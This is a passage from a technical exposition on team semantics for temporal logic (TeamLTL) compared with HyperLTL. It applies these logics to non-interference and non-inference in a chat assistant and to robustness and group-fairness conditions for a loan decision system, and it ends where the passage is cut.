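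Å restores the ordinary meaning of LTL. Å F p says that every run eventually reaches p, with no common moment. This looks like a weaker and simpler requirement than F p, but Virtema and colleagues prove that TeamLTL can't express it without Å, even with ⊘ added. Their proof uses a team with one trace for each n, on which p is true only at step n, and then adds a silent trace on which p is never true. Å F p is true before the addition and false after it. Every formula without Å that held of the original team still holds:

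- At any step, p is true on at most one of the original traces, so p can't hold of an infinite team of them. If ¬p holds of such a team, it holds of the silent trace too.
- If the formula splits the team, at least one part is infinite, and the silent trace can join that part.
- Temporal operators move all traces together, so the steps that worked before still work.

### Atoms that relate values

The dependence atom dep(x; y) is true when any two traces in the team that agree on x also agree on y. For the lender, dep(q; y) means that all qualified applicants got the same decision as each other, and so did all unqualified applicants. The atom dep(; y) means that y has the same value on every trace in the team, so it is equivalent to y ⊘ ¬y.

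The arguments can also be LTL formulas, which are evaluated on each trace separately. For example, dep(F i; F o) means that whether Bob's prompt bit ever comes on determines whether the reply bit ever does. If the arguments are plain propositions, the atom compares the traces only at the current step.

Splitjunctions can weaken dependence atoms in useful ways. Virtema and colleagues give the example G dep(i₁, i₂; o) ∨ G dep(i₂, i₃; o), which is true if the runs can be divided into two parts, one where the first two inputs determine the output at every step and one where the last two do. But splitting can also remove a requirement entirely. The formula dep(q; y) ∨ dep(q; y) is true of every lender, because we can put all approvals in one part and all refusals in the other, which makes y constant in each.

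The inclusion atom x ⊆ y is true when every combination of values that x takes on some run is also a combination that y takes on some run. Virtema and colleagues use (o, s) ⊆ (o, ¬s) to express a form of non-inference. For each run, another run must have the same current output and the opposite secret bit, so the output never reveals the secret. Like the HyperLTL version of non-inference, this atom can become false when we remove runs.

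Dependence and inclusion atoms are special cases of generalised atoms, which Antti Kuusisto introduced in first-order logic. As Virtema and colleagues define it, a generalised atom takes some LTL formulas, collects the combinations of truth values they have on the team's traces, and checks whether this set of combinations is on a list of acceptable sets. The propositions q and y have four possible combinations, which form 16 sets. The atom dep(q; y) accepts nine of these sets, because for each value of q the team may contain only approvals, only refusals or no applicants.

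The truth of such an atom does not depend on how many traces have each combination. A lender that approves one qualified applicant and refuses another produces the same set of combinations as a lender that approves one and refuses 999, so generalised atoms are unsuitable for measuring approval rates. Krebs and colleagues use a somewhat different definition, in which a first-order formula quantifies over the traces in the team. If that formula can express that two traces are different, it can require at least two approvals, but that still doesn't specify a rate.

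Virtema and colleagues prove that ⊘ and Å together can express every generalised atom that stays true when we remove traces. If we add ∼⊥, they can express all generalised atoms. The translation goes through the acceptable cases one by one. For dep(q; y), there are four ways in which qualification can determine the decision:

y ⊘ ¬y ⊘ (q ↔ y) ⊘ (q ↔ ¬y)

The lender approves everyone, no one, exactly the qualified applicants, or exactly the unqualified ones. (Here q ↔ y abbreviates (q ∧ y) ∨ (¬q ∧ ¬y).) With n yes-or-no inputs, there are 2^(2^n) cases, or about 4.3 billion for five inputs. The atom therefore makes formulas much shorter even where it adds no expressive power.

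### Closure properties

A downward closed formula, like a downward closed hyperproperty, stays true when we remove traces from the team. Three other properties also relate a formula's truth on one team to its truth on others:

- A formula is union closed if, whenever it is true of some teams, it is true of their union.
- It is flat if it is true of a team exactly when it is true of each trace alone.
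- It is k-coherent if it is true of a team exactly when it is true of every subset of at most k traces.

A formula is flat exactly when it is both downward closed and union closed. For formulas that the empty team satisfies, flatness is the same as 1-coherence. On a team with a single trace, every TeamLTL formula has the same truth value as in LTL.

| Formula | Downward closed? | Union closed? | k-coherent? |
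|---|---|---|---|
| p, ¬p and Å φ | Yes | Yes | For k = 1 |
| dep(q; y) and y ⊘ ¬y | Yes | No | For k = 2 |
| F p | Yes | No | For no k |
| (o, s) ⊆ (o, ¬s) | No | Yes | For no k |
| ∼p | No | Yes | For no k |

Formulas built from propositions and their negations with ∧, ∨, X and G are flat, so TeamLTL agrees with LTL on them. The operators F, U and R preserve downward closure but can break union closure, because they require a common step. For example, the teams {t} and {u} both satisfy F o, but {t, u} doesn't. The operator ⊘ also preserves downward closure but can break union closure, because it requires a common choice. Formulas with ∼ need not have any of these properties. The formula A φ is downward closed for every φ, because a subset of a subset of T is a subset of T.

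F p isn't k-coherent for any k. A counterexample is the team that has, for each n, a run that ends after exactly n steps, where p means that the run has ended. Every finite subset has a step by which all its runs have ended, but the whole team has no such step.

Being k-coherent is weaker than being a k-safety property, because a violation may depend on whole runs, not just finite prefixes. For example, a version of non-interference that puts a condition on Bob's prompts over the entire run is 2-coherent but isn't a k-safety property for any k.

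### What HyperLTL and TeamLTL can each express

Neither TeamLTL nor HyperLTL can express everything the other can. TeamLTL is downward closed, so it can't express the HyperLTL formula ∃π. p_π, which is true when p holds at the first step of some run. Krebs and colleagues take a team of two runs, one with p at the first step and one without p at any step. The formula is true of this team, so an equivalent TeamLTL formula would be too, and by downward closure it would also be true of the subset containing only the run without p. But ∃π. p_π is false of that subset. The argument also covers TeamLTL with dependence atoms, which are downward closed too, but not TeamLTL with ∼, where ∼¬p is true exactly when some run starts with p.

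In the other direction, HyperLTL can't express the TeamLTL formula F p. Krebs and colleagues rely here on *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logics* (Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat, 2014), which compares HyperCTL*, a logic that contains HyperLTL, with a temporal logic of knowledge. An agent who can count steps but observes nothing else knows that p is false exactly when p is false at that step on every possible run. Bozzelli and colleagues prove that HyperCTL* can't express "at some step after the first, the agent knows that p is false", even for finite transition systems. Swapping p and ¬p turns this property into the TeamLTL formula X F p. If HyperLTL could express F p, it could also express X F p, by placing an X directly after the quantifiers.

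*Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* by Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025) studies a logic that quantifies over both traces and times, in which the team-semantic formula F p becomes "there is a time i such that, for every trace π, p is true on π at i". In HyperLTL, the trace quantifiers come before the temporal operators, so ∀π. F p_π allows p to hold at a different time on each trace. The formula ∀π ∀π′. F(p_π ∧ p_π′) requires p to hold at the same time on both traces in each pair, but that time can differ between pairs.

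Bounded termination is the usual example of something HyperLTL can't express, but the example works only if p can become false again. If p stays true once it is true, as "the run has ended" does, HyperLTL can name a run that ends last:

∃π ∀π′. F p_π ∧ G(p_π → p_π′)

This says that some run π ends and that, whenever π has ended, every other run has ended too. If all runs meet a shared deadline, such a run exists, because one of the ending times is the latest. The same method works for F G ¬a, which says that after some common moment a never occurs on any run. Like termination, "a never occurs again" stays true once it is true, so HyperLTL can pick out a run on which a stops last. This contradicts Virtema and colleagues, who say that HyperLTL can't express the property. HyperLTL does fall short when an event can come and go and must happen on all runs at once.

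Virtema and colleagues' case for the team style begins with brevity. LTL became popular partly because its operators replace explicit talk about points in time, and they hope that a logic without trace quantifiers will have a similar advantage. One of their examples is a system in which an unknown input determines whether a run belongs to a group that agrees on a or to a group that agrees on b. In TeamLTL with ⊘, this is:

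G(a ⊘ ¬a) ∨ G(b ⊘ ¬b)

In HyperLTL, it needs three quantifiers, two of them to pick a representative of each group:

∃π₁ ∃π₂ ∀π. G(a_π₁ ↔ a_π) ∨ G(b_π₂ ↔ b_π)

A HyperLTL formula also has a fixed number of trace variables, which *On the Expressive Power of TeamLTL and First-Order Team Logic over Hyperproperties* (2021) treats as a serious limitation. A TeamLTL formula instead applies to all the traces in a team, however many there are. If a requirement needs a new kind of comparison, one can add an atom for it without changing the rest of the logic.

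Names have the advantage of letting a formula follow the same two runs from beginning to end, as the non-interference formula does when it compares all their prompts and then all their replies. They can also pick out one run that must exist. *The Complexity of Asynchronous HyperLTL* (2026) points out that HyperLTL also has many model-checking tools.

For requirements that compare a fixed number of runs, team semantics adds no expressive power. Virtema and colleagues prove that HyperLTL with k universal quantifiers can express every k-coherent property that TeamLTL can, even when TeamLTL includes ∼. This covers global robustness, individual fairness for deterministic models and the usual form of non-interference, which all compare two runs. For these, the choice of logic depends on convenience and on how much computation checking takes.

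### When each trace has its own clock

Lockstep time is a strong assumption because two runs of a program may do the same things at different speeds. Evaluating a formula synchronously then means comparing steps that don't correspond. In asynchronous TeamLTL, F φ holds if we can choose a separate number k_t for each trace t so that φ holds on the team left after removing the first k_t steps of each trace. G φ holds if φ holds for every such choice. The team {t, u} now satisfies F o, with k_t = 1 and k_u = 2, so F o and F o ∨ F o have the same meaning.

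*Set Semantics for Asynchronous TeamLTL* (Kontinen, Sandström and Virtema, 2023) corrects a mistake in the original definition's clause for R by treating G as a basic operator instead. With that correction, every formula of plain asynchronous TeamLTL is flat. The proof goes from smaller formulas to larger ones, and the step for F shows why it works. Suppose φ is flat. F φ holds of a team when we can choose a number k_t for each trace t such that φ holds of all the shortened traces together. By flatness, φ then holds of each shortened trace alone, and vice versa. Since we can choose each number independently, such numbers exist exactly when each trace satisfies F φ in ordinary LTL.

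In plain asynchronous TeamLTL, a team therefore satisfies a formula exactly when every trace in it satisfies the formula under ordinary LTL, as in HyperLTL with a single universal quantifier. If p marks termination, F p means only that every run ends. The logic can't express any hyperproperty that isn't a trace property.

Operators and atoms that describe whole teams prevent the collapse. For example, y ⊘ ¬y still requires all decisions to be the same. *A Remark on the Expressivity of Asynchronous TeamLTL and HyperLTL* (2024) shows that when teams are sets, adding ⊘ gives a logic that can express exactly what can be built with "and" and "or" from HyperLTL formulas that have one universal quantifier each. In HyperLTL, y ⊘ ¬y becomes (∀π. y_π) ∨ (∀π. ¬y_π).

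Atoms can also become stricter without a shared clock. In the synchronous version, G((o, s) ⊆ (o, ¬s)) means that an observer who sees the outputs at any one step can't infer the secret bit. Kontinen and colleagues explain that in the asynchronous version this has to hold however the runs line up in time.

Many real systems lie between these extremes because their processes follow some schedule without moving in lockstep. Gutsfeld and colleagues handle this with time evaluation functions, which give how far each trace has advanced at each tick of a global clock. At every tick, each trace advances by one step or stays put, and at least one trace advances. A formula can then express that a requirement holds for some schedule or for all schedules. Synchronous TeamLTL is the special case in which every trace advances at every tick.

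## Stating non-interference and robustness in TeamLTL

A natural first attempt at non-interference for the assistant is to require a dependence atom at every step:

G dep(i; o)

At each step, all runs with the same prompt bit at that step must have the same reply bit. If a system satisfies this, any two runs with the same prompts throughout also have the same replies throughout. The formula therefore guarantees non-interference, but it also rejects many assistants that leak nothing.

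### Memory and the dependence atom

Suppose an assistant always repeats Bob's previous bit. Two of its runs are:

t = {i}, {o}, ∅, ∅, …

u = ∅, ∅, ∅, ∅, …

At step 1 the prompt bit is off in both runs, but the reply bit is on in t and off in u, so dep(i; o) is false there. Yet the replies depend only on Bob's own messages. Any chat assistant that remembers the conversation fails in the same way. If Bob asks "And on Tuesday?", the right answer depends on whether he was asking about the weather or trains.

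The arguments of an atom can be LTL formulas, which look forward in time, so we can let each reply depend on the current prompt and the one before it:

dep(i; o) ∧ G dep(i, X i; X o)

The assistant that repeats the previous bit satisfies this, but one that keeps repeating the first bit Bob sent doesn't. Extending the formula to cover the last hundred prompts wouldn't help, because the first prompt will eventually be older than that.

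Dependence atoms work better when all the inputs arrive at once, which is not the case in a conversation. Krebs and colleagues use dep(i; o) without G to express "input determinism", which means that the same input always produces the same behaviour. This covers only the first step, which is enough for a classifier. *On the Complexity of Linear Temporal Logic with Team Semantics* (Lück, 2020) gives a formula for programs that read their inputs at the start and deliver their outputs at the end. For each output bit, it requires dep(in₁, …, inₙ; G(end → out)), so the initial inputs determine whether the bit is on once the run has ended.

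### Comparing whole conversations

To allow for memory, the formula has to compare all of Bob's prompts before it compares any replies:

A(G(i ⊘ ¬i) → G(o ⊘ ¬o))

The formula i ⊘ ¬i is true when the prompt bit has the same value on every run in the team. The whole formula therefore means that in every subteam where the prompts always agree, the replies always agree.

The arrow here is not the earlier abbreviation, which put ¬ in front of a proposition. Between two formulas about a whole team, φ → ψ means ∼φ ⊘ ψ, as Lück defines it. The quantifier A also relies on ∼. Written out in full, the formula becomes:

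∼(⊤ ∨ (G(i ⊘ ¬i) ∧ ∼G(o ⊘ ¬o)))

The formula above means that no subteam has prompts that always agree and replies that sometimes differ. Lück writes the ordinary dependence atom in the same way, but without either G. This formula has G inside the atom, so it compares complete conversations, whereas G dep(i; o) has G outside and compares prompts and replies one step at a time.

The runs t and u now satisfy the formula. Their prompts differ at step 0, so the formula doesn't constrain them as a pair, and a single run always agrees with itself. The merged assistant from the first section fails, as it should, because its two runs always have the same prompts but never the same replies.

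Without A, an assistant that leaks could still satisfy the formula. If we add a third run with every bit off to the merged assistant, the prompts of the whole team no longer agree. The condition G(i ⊘ ¬i) is then false, so the implication is true despite the leak. A prevents this by also checking the subteam of only the original two runs.

Virtema and colleagues use a device that can remove the ∼ hidden in the arrow. The inclusion atoms ⊤ ⊆ i and ⊥ ⊆ i together say that, in a non-empty team, i is on in some run and off in another. Non-interference then becomes:

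A(F(⊤ ⊆ i ∧ ⊥ ⊆ i) ⊘ G(o ⊘ ¬o))

This version requires that, in every subteam, either the prompts differ at some step or the replies always agree. It still needs the universal subteam quantifier A, which plain TeamLTL doesn't have.

The non-interference formula is 2-coherent even though it uses ∼. If a team violates it, some subteam has the same prompts throughout but different replies at some step k. One run in that subteam has the reply bit on at step k and another has it off, and these two runs alone violate the formula. Conversely, A makes the formula downward closed, so if a team satisfies it, every pair of runs in the team does too.

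On a pair of runs, the formula says exactly what the HyperLTL formula for non-interference says. The translation by Virtema and colleagues shows this mechanically. It replaces the team with a fixed list of trace names, here π and π′:

- A proposition must hold on every name in the list, so i ⊘ ¬i becomes i_π ↔ i_π′.
- ∼ becomes ordinary negation.
- A splitjunction becomes a choice among all the ways of covering the list with two smaller lists.
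- As a result, A becomes a conjunction over the four subsets of {π, π′}.

The empty set and the two single names contribute nothing, which leaves G(i_π ↔ i_π′) → G(o_π ↔ o_π′). The translated formula can be exponentially longer than the original, because k names have 3^k covers and nesting splitjunctions multiplies these counts. Here the translation is short, and it lets existing HyperLTL methods check the requirement.

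The stricter version of non-interference, which looks at prompts only up to the step where the replies first differ, needs one more operator. φ W ψ ("weak until") holds when, at every step, φ holds at that step or ψ has held by then. The stricter version is:

A((o ⊘ ¬o) W ∼(i ⊘ ¬i))

Replies have to agree until the prompts differ. If the assistant samples randomly, we can treat the seed r as a public input by replacing i ⊘ ¬i with (i ⊘ ¬i) ∧ (r ⊘ ¬r) in either formula. Longer prompts need one such conjunct for each bit, so the formula grows linearly with the prompt's length.

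### What splitting adds

Some systems have several modes of operation, with different inputs mattering in each. Take an assistant with three public input bits. In some conversations its reply bit is on when i₁ and i₂ are both on, and in others when i₂ and i₃ are both on. Even all three inputs together don't determine the reply, because on the input 1, 1, 0 the two modes give different answers. The formula by Virtema and colleagues with a splitjunction is nevertheless true:

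G dep(i₁, i₂; o) ∨ G dep(i₂, i₃; o)

We can put each conversation in the part for its mode, without having a proposition that records the mode.

The splitjunction must be outside G so that each run stays in one part forever. The formula G(dep(i₁, i₂; o) ∨ dep(i₂, i₃; o)) allows a new split at every step, so every system satisfies it, just as every lender satisfies dep(q; y) ∨ dep(q; y).

Splitting also makes a formula sensitive to more than two runs, even though each atom compares only pairs. Suppose an odd number n ≥ 3 of runs are arranged in a circle. At step j, run j and the next run around the circle have all three inputs on but give different replies, while all bits are off in the remaining runs. Neighbours therefore can't be in the same part. The two parts would have to alternate around the circle, which is impossible when n is odd but works if we remove any one run. Since n can be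 arbitrarily large, the formula isn't k-coherent for any k, and no HyperLTL formula with only universal quantifiers is equivalent to it.

But a split can hide a leak. Suppose Alice's private bit stays the same throughout a conversation, and the assistant sends it to Bob at every step. The runs with replies always on can form one part and those with replies always off the other, so the formula is true. Which part a run belongs to is the secret itself. If the mode is public, a proposition m can record it at the first step and force the right split:

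(m ∧ G dep(i₁, i₂; o)) ∨ (¬m ∧ G dep(i₂, i₃; o))

The leaking assistant now fails, because runs with the same mode and the same inputs have different replies.

The same technique can express observational determinism, for which Finkbeiner compares only the public inputs at the start, without any use of ∼. With one initial input bit i, the formula is:

(i ∧ G(o ⊘ ¬o)) ∨ (¬i ∧ G(o ⊘ ¬o))

All runs that begin with i on must go in the first part and all others in the second, and the replies within each part must agree. With n initial bits, this needs 2^n parts. Splitting the runs this way doesn't extend to non-interference, because there are infinitely many possible sequences of prompts.

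### Non-inference and what Bob can still learn

Putting G in front of the inclusion atom for non-inference, (o, s) ⊆ (o, ¬s), requires the atom to hold at every step. An assistant that sends Alice's current bit to Bob fails immediately, since no other run has the same reply o and the opposite private bit s.

The atom is stricter in one way than the earlier HyperLTL formula for non-inference. The formula accepts a system in which seeing the reply on reveals that Alice's bit is off, but the atom rejects it because no run has both the reply and Alice's bit on.

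In other ways the atom is weaker, and a system can satisfy it while telling Bob a good deal. One gap is that it leaves out Bob's own prompts. Suppose the assistant sends Alice's bit unchanged when Bob's prompt bit is off and inverts it when the prompt bit is on. The atom is true, because each reply can occur with either private bit, but Bob knows which prompt he sent and can undo the inversion. The prompt has to appear on both sides:

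G((i, o, s) ⊆ (i, o, ¬s))

This still compares the reply only with Alice's current bit, so an assistant that sends her previous bit passes. The atom (X o, s) ⊆ (X o, ¬s) detects a delay of one step but misses leaks that Bob can find only by combining replies. For example, the assistant could first send the result of a coin toss and then say whether it differed from Alice's first bit. Neither reply alone reveals that bit, but together they do. To detect this, the atom has to list both replies, as in (o, X o, s) ⊆ (o, X o, ¬s). The HyperLTL formula needs no such list because it requires one run to match throughout the whole conversation.

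Secrets with several bits raise a similar problem. If Alice has two private bits and the assistant reveals only whether they are equal, Bob can't work out either bit alone. Separate atoms for the two bits are both true. To keep every combination possible, we can require that changing one bit while holding the other fixed never rules out the reply:

((o, s₁, s₂) ⊆ (o, ¬s₁, s₂)) ∧ ((o, s₁, s₂) ⊆ (o, s₁, ¬s₂))

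The atom ignores probabilities, whichever replies and secrets are listed. It is true of the earlier assistant that sends Alice's bit correctly 99% of the time, because every combination of reply and secret is possible. Yet if her bit was equally likely to be on or off, Bob can be 99% sure of it after one reply. If the bit stays the same for three steps and the errors are independent, three matching replies give odds of 970,299 to 1 that they are correct. Gutsfeld and colleagues count repeated traces by using multisets as teams, but this doesn't help, because the atom checks only whether a matching trace exists.

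Gutsfeld and colleagues also join the two sorts of atom with a splitjunction. If c₁ and c₂ are confidential outputs, a synchronous version of their example is:

G dep(c₁, c₂; s) ∨ G((o, s) ⊆ (o, ¬s))

The formula requires that the runs can be split into two parts. In the first, the confidential outputs determine the secret, and in the second, an observer, Bob, can't infer it from the public outputs. This is a weak security requirement because if the confidential outputs always determine the secret, every run can go in the first part, and the formula places no limit on what Bob sees.

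The table applies the three main formulas to six assistants, assuming that Bob and Alice can each send any bit at any step.

| What the assistant sends Bob | Leaks Alice's data? | G dep(i; o) | A(G(i ⊘ ¬i) → G(o ⊘ ¬o)) | G((i, o, s) ⊆ (i, o, ¬s)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's current bit | No | True | True | True |
| Bob's previous bit | No | False | True | True |
| A coin toss | No | False | False | True |
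| Alice's current bit | Yes | False | False | False |
| Alice's previous bit | Yes | False | False | True |
| Alice's current bit, correct 99% of the time | Yes | False | False | True |

### Robustness and close inputs

Robustness requires the same output for similar inputs, whereas a dependence atom over all the input bits requires it only for identical ones. Suppose a lender rounds credit scores to four bands, numbered 0 to 3, and records the band number in binary as two bits, x₁ and x₂. It refuses bands 0 and 1 and approves bands 2 and 3. If y is the decision, the atom dep(x₁, x₂; y) is true, because everyone in the same band gets the same decision. But if neighbouring bands count as close, the lender's rule isn't robust, because bands 1 and 2 get different decisions.

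Several dependence atoms together can express one kind of closeness. If two inputs are close when they differ in at most one bit, we can leave out each input bit in turn and require the others to determine the output. For three bits, this is:

dep(x₂, x₃; y) ∧ dep(x₁, x₃; y) ∧ dep(x₁, x₂; y)

A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels would need 784 atoms. Allowing any three pixels to change would mean covering about 80 million combinations of pixels. This method doesn't suit the credit bands directly, because the neighbouring bands 01 and 10 differ in both bits, while 00 and 10 differ in only one but aren't neighbours.

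A generalised atom can use any measure of closeness, because its definition is a list of acceptable sets of value combinations. We can define close(x₁, x₂; y) to accept a set when any two combinations in it with equal or neighbouring bands have the same decision. Four bands and two decisions give eight combinations and therefore 256 sets. The new atom accepts 41 of them, while dep(x₁, x₂; y) accepts 81.

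Removing runs never makes this atom false, so by the expressive-completeness theorem of Virtema and colleagues, ⊘ and Å are enough to express it, without ∼. As with dep(q; y), their construction joins one formula for each acceptable set with ⊘. (Here we can omit Å, since the arguments are plain propositions.) Sets contained in a larger acceptable set are redundant, which leaves six cases:

- The lender approves everyone.
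- It refuses everyone.
- It refuses band 0 and approves bands 2 and 3, and nobody is in band 1.
- It refuses bands 0 and 1 and approves band 3, and nobody is in band 2.
- The remaining two cases are the previous two with approval and refusal exchanged.

If b₀ to b₃ stand for the four bands, the third case is the formula (b₀ ∧ ¬y) ∨ ((b₂ ∨ b₃) ∧ y).

As with dependence atoms, the number of cases grows doubly exponentially. An input with 256 levels, such as the brightness of a pixel, takes eight bits. Adding one output bit gives about 10^154 possible sets, of which about 3 × 10^53 remain after we remove the redundant ones.

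For this atom, though, there is a much shorter formula. To compare bands 1 and 2, we can write:

(¬b₁ ∧ ¬b₂) ∨ (y ⊘ ¬y)

All runs in bands 1 and 2 have to go in the second part, where every run has the same decision. Joining three such formulas with ∧, one for each neighbouring pair, gives an equivalent of close(x₁, x₂; y). An input with 256 levels needs only 255 of them. The doubly exponential size therefore comes from a construction that works for every atom, and robustness can be stated without that construction. With n input bits there can still be up to about 4^n / 2 close pairs, so listing pairs is impractical for a whole image.

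Another option is to add the atom to the logic as a primitive. Replacing "the same inputs" with "close inputs" in the first-order definition of dependence by Krebs and colleagues gives the robustness atom.

Under literal robustness, a lender with applicants in every band must still treat everyone the same, but an atom can also encode a relaxed definition, such as the one with an extra output class. With a second output bit for "refer to a human", the list can accept any close pair in which at least one applicant is referred. A lender could then refuse band 0, refer band 1 and approve the rest.

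For a system that runs over many steps, putting G in front of the robustness atom brings back the problem with memory, since it again compares only current inputs. We can instead count the steps at which the inputs differ. Finkbeiner does this in HyperLTL with a recursive formula for Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences differ, and uses it to keep the code words of an error-resistant code far apart. A similar recursion works in TeamLTL:

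H₀ = G(i ⊘ ¬i)

H_d = (i ⊘ ¬i) W X H_{d−1}

H_d is true of a team when its runs have different prompts at no more than d steps. The robustness requirement is A(H_d → G(o ⊘ ¬o)), which for d = 0 is the non-interference formula. If Bob can send any prompts and each reply depends only on what the assistant has read so far, the assistant can meet the requirement for any d ≥ 1 only by ignoring his prompts, because a series of one-bit changes can turn any finite conversation into any other of the same length.

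## Why group fairness needs frequencies

Group fairness depends on how often each outcome occurs, and a set of traces doesn't record that. Take two logs of eight loan applications, in which every applicant is qualified and half of them belong to group a:

| Trace | Applicant and decision | Unequal log | Equal log |
|---|---|---|---|
| {q, a, y} | In group a, approved | 3 | 2 |
| {q, a} | In group a, refused | 1 | 2 |
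| {q, y} | Outside group a, approved | 1 | 2 |
| {q} | Outside group a, refused | 3 | 2 |

In the unequal log, the lender approved 75% of the applicants in group a and 25% of the others. In the equal log, it approved 50% of each group. Demographic parity therefore holds in the equal log and fails by 50 percentage points in the unequal one. The same is true of equal opportunity, because every applicant is qualified.

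The two logs are identical as sets of traces. Each contains the same four traces, and a set doesn't record how many applications produced each one. Any formula that we evaluate on sets therefore has the same truth value on both logs, whether it is in HyperLTL or in TeamLTL with any of its operators and atoms. The same holds for hyperproperties in general. Counting each distinct trace once doesn't help, because the approval rate is then 50% for both groups in both logs, and the unequal log passes.

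### Numbering the applications

An obvious repair is to number the applications. Three propositions, n₁, n₂ and n₃, are enough to number eight applications in binary. No two traces in a log are then equal, so each log becomes a set of eight traces, and the two sets differ. *Logics with Multiteam Semantics* (2020) similarly notes that we can treat a collection that allows repeats as an ordinary team if nothing in it occurs twice.

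TeamLTL can then count by splitting the team. Let "single" abbreviate (n₁ ⊘ ¬n₁) ∧ (n₂ ⊘ ¬n₂) ∧ (n₃ ⊘ ¬n₃). This is true when all traces in a team have the same number, which means that the team contains at most one trace. Now take the formula:

(a ∨ ¬y) ∨ single

Members of group a and refused applicants can all go in the part that satisfies a ∨ ¬y. Approved applicants outside the group can't go there, so the formula is true only if there is at most one of them. The formula is true of the unequal log and false of the equal one. With k copies of "single", it allows at most k approvals outside group a. Similar formulas limit refusals outside the group or decisions within it.

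Because each group has four applicants, "at most k approvals and at most 4 − k refusals" means exactly k approvals. For each k from 0 to 4, we can write a formula that requires this of both groups, and then join the five formulas with ⊘. The result expresses demographic parity without ∼. It contains 40 copies of "single". For 1,000 applicants in each group, it would contain about two million copies, each with 11 conjuncts instead of three.

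Each size of log needs its own formula. Suppose that application number j carries a proposition n that is true only at step j, while a and y keep their values throughout. Evaluating a TeamLTL formula then involves moving along the steps and choosing subteams, which amounts to choosing positions in the log and sets of positions. Büchi, Elgot and Trakhtenbrot proved that a finite automaton can check any condition on finite sequences defined in those terms. Such an automaton has a fixed amount of memory, so it can't compare two approval rates in logs of unlimited length. So with this numbering, no single TeamLTL formula expresses parity for logs of every length, even if it uses ∼. The argument doesn't cover traces that carry more information, such as those that encode counters in undecidability proofs.

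Numbering also helps only with a log, or with a deterministic model and a fixed list of applicants. If a lender decides at random, its transition system has, for every number, one trace with an approval and one with a rejection, whatever the approval rates are.

### What set-based formulas can express

TeamLTL can express some conditions related to fairness without numbers or frequencies. One is the dependence atom dep(q; y), which means that qualification alone determines the decision. Both logs violate it, because qualified applicants got different decisions.

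When dep(q; y) is true, equalised odds holds exactly. Among equally qualified applicants, the lender approves either everyone or no one, whichever group they belong to, so frequencies don't matter. But the atom is much stricter than equalised odds, because it is false of any lender that approves some qualified applicants and refuses others because of their income, even if it approves both groups at the same rate.

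An inclusion atom gives a weaker condition:

(q, a, y) ⊆ (q, ¬a, y)

Every applicant must have an equally qualified counterpart in the other group who got the same decision. Every outcome open to one group is then open to the other. This condition has the same form as the non-inference atom, with group membership in place of Alice's secret. Both logs satisfy it, since each contains an approved and a refused applicant from each group.

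Whether this atom is true depends little on the size of a disparity. Suppose all applicants are qualified, and a lender approves 999 of 1,000 in group a and 1 of 1,000 outside it. The atom is true, even though the approval rates differ by 99.8 percentage points. If the lender instead approves all 1,000 in group a and 999 of 1,000 outside it, the gap is only 0.1 percentage points, but the atom is false because nobody in group a was refused. The atom can also be false merely because of who applied. If the only unqualified applicant belongs to group a, nobody outside the group can provide the match that the atom requires.

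The atom does detect total exclusion, because it is false when a lender approves some qualified applicants in group a but none outside it. Requiring that no group be completely barred is reasonable, but it is far weaker than requiring equal rates.

### Teams with weights

To express rates, we have to change what a team is. Team semantics for first-order logic already has two ways to do this, both described in *Probabilistic team semantics* (Durand, Hannula and colleagues, 2018). A multiteam records how many times each member occurs. A probabilistic team gives each member a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. Durand and colleagues motivate this with database tables, which often contain duplicate rows. In a table of poll results, for instance, the duplicates are the information that matters.

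The multiteam for the unequal log has the counts 3, 1, 1 and 3 from the table of traces. Dividing by eight gives the probabilistic team 3/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 3/8. For the equal log, all four probabilities are 1/4. A proposition is true of a weighted team when it is true of every member with positive weight, so the sizes of the positive weights have no effect until we add atoms that compare them.

The important atom for fairness is independence. In ordinary team semantics, y ⊥ a means that any value of y and any value of a that occur in the team also occur together on some trace. Both logs satisfy it, since all four combinations occur. The probabilistic version, y ⊥⊥ a, requires more, namely that for all values u and v:

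P(y = u and a = v) = P(y = u) · P(a = v)

This is demographic parity, provided that both groups have some applicants. In the unequal log, the probability that an applicant is in group a and approved is 3/8. The overall approval rate and the share of applicants in group a are both 1/2, and their product is 1/4, so the atom is false. In the equal log, all four combinations of group and decision have probability 1/4, so the atom is true.

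| Formula | Unequal log | Equal log |
|---|---|---|
| dep(q; y) | False | False |
| (q, a, y) ⊆ (q, ¬a, y) | True | True |
| y ⊥ a, on sets | True | True |
| y ⊥⊥ a, on weighted teams | False | True |

A conditional version covers equalised odds. The atom y ⊥⊥_q a means that y and a are independent among the qualified applicants and also among the unqualified ones. For equal opportunity, which concerns only the qualified, we can use a splitjunction:

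¬q ∨ (q ∧ y ⊥⊥ a)

All unqualified applicants must go in the part for ¬q and all qualified ones in the other, so the formula tests independence among exactly the qualified. Durand and colleagues use the same device to write a formula about voters who switched parties between two elections. As with dependence atoms, a careless split makes the requirement trivial. Every lender satisfies (y ⊥⊥ a) ∨ (y ⊥⊥ a), because approvals can go in one part and rejections in the other, and a decision that never varies is independent of everything.

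Exact independence is usually too strict for real data. If one group has three applicants and the other has four, the approval rates can be equal only if the lender approves everyone or no one. The logic can also express a tolerance, though less directly. Durand and colleagues give a formula for one condition being at least twice as probable as another. They also prove that independence together with the atom x ≈ y, which means that x and y have the same distribution, is exactly as expressive as a certain second-order logic that can add and multiply probabilities. That arithmetic is enough to express a limit on the difference between two rates.

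Evaluating one of these atoms on a log takes only a few counts and multiplications, but splitjunctions can make checking hard. Durand and colleagues show that for multiteams, some fixed formulas that use only ≈ and no quantifiers are NP-complete to check. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time. Their proof encodes the exact cover problem, in which we must select sets from a collection so that every element is in exactly one selected set. The multiteam has a row for each element of each set, and the splitjunction selects the rows.

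The proof fails for probabilistic teams because a split can divide the weight of a single row. The sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 1} have no exact cover, but selecting half of each gives every element a total weight of 1, so the formula is true. *Tractability frontiers in probabilistic team semantics and existential second-order logic* (2020) connects the logic with ≈ to linear programming and shows that each fixed formula can be checked on probabilistic teams in polynomial time.

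### Adding time

These weighted logics have no temporal operators. A weighted TeamLTL would be easy to define, but no version with probabilistic atoms appears to have been published. Krebs and colleagues mention that multisets of traces would allow quantitative atoms, but they use sets because multisets would make no meaningful difference to TeamLTL without such atoms.

Gutsfeld and colleagues do use multisets, which they represent by attaching a unique index to each trace. Formulas can't read the indices, but the two parts of a split must be disjoint, so adding ∼ makes some counting possible. The following formula is true exactly when the lender approved at least three applicants in group a:

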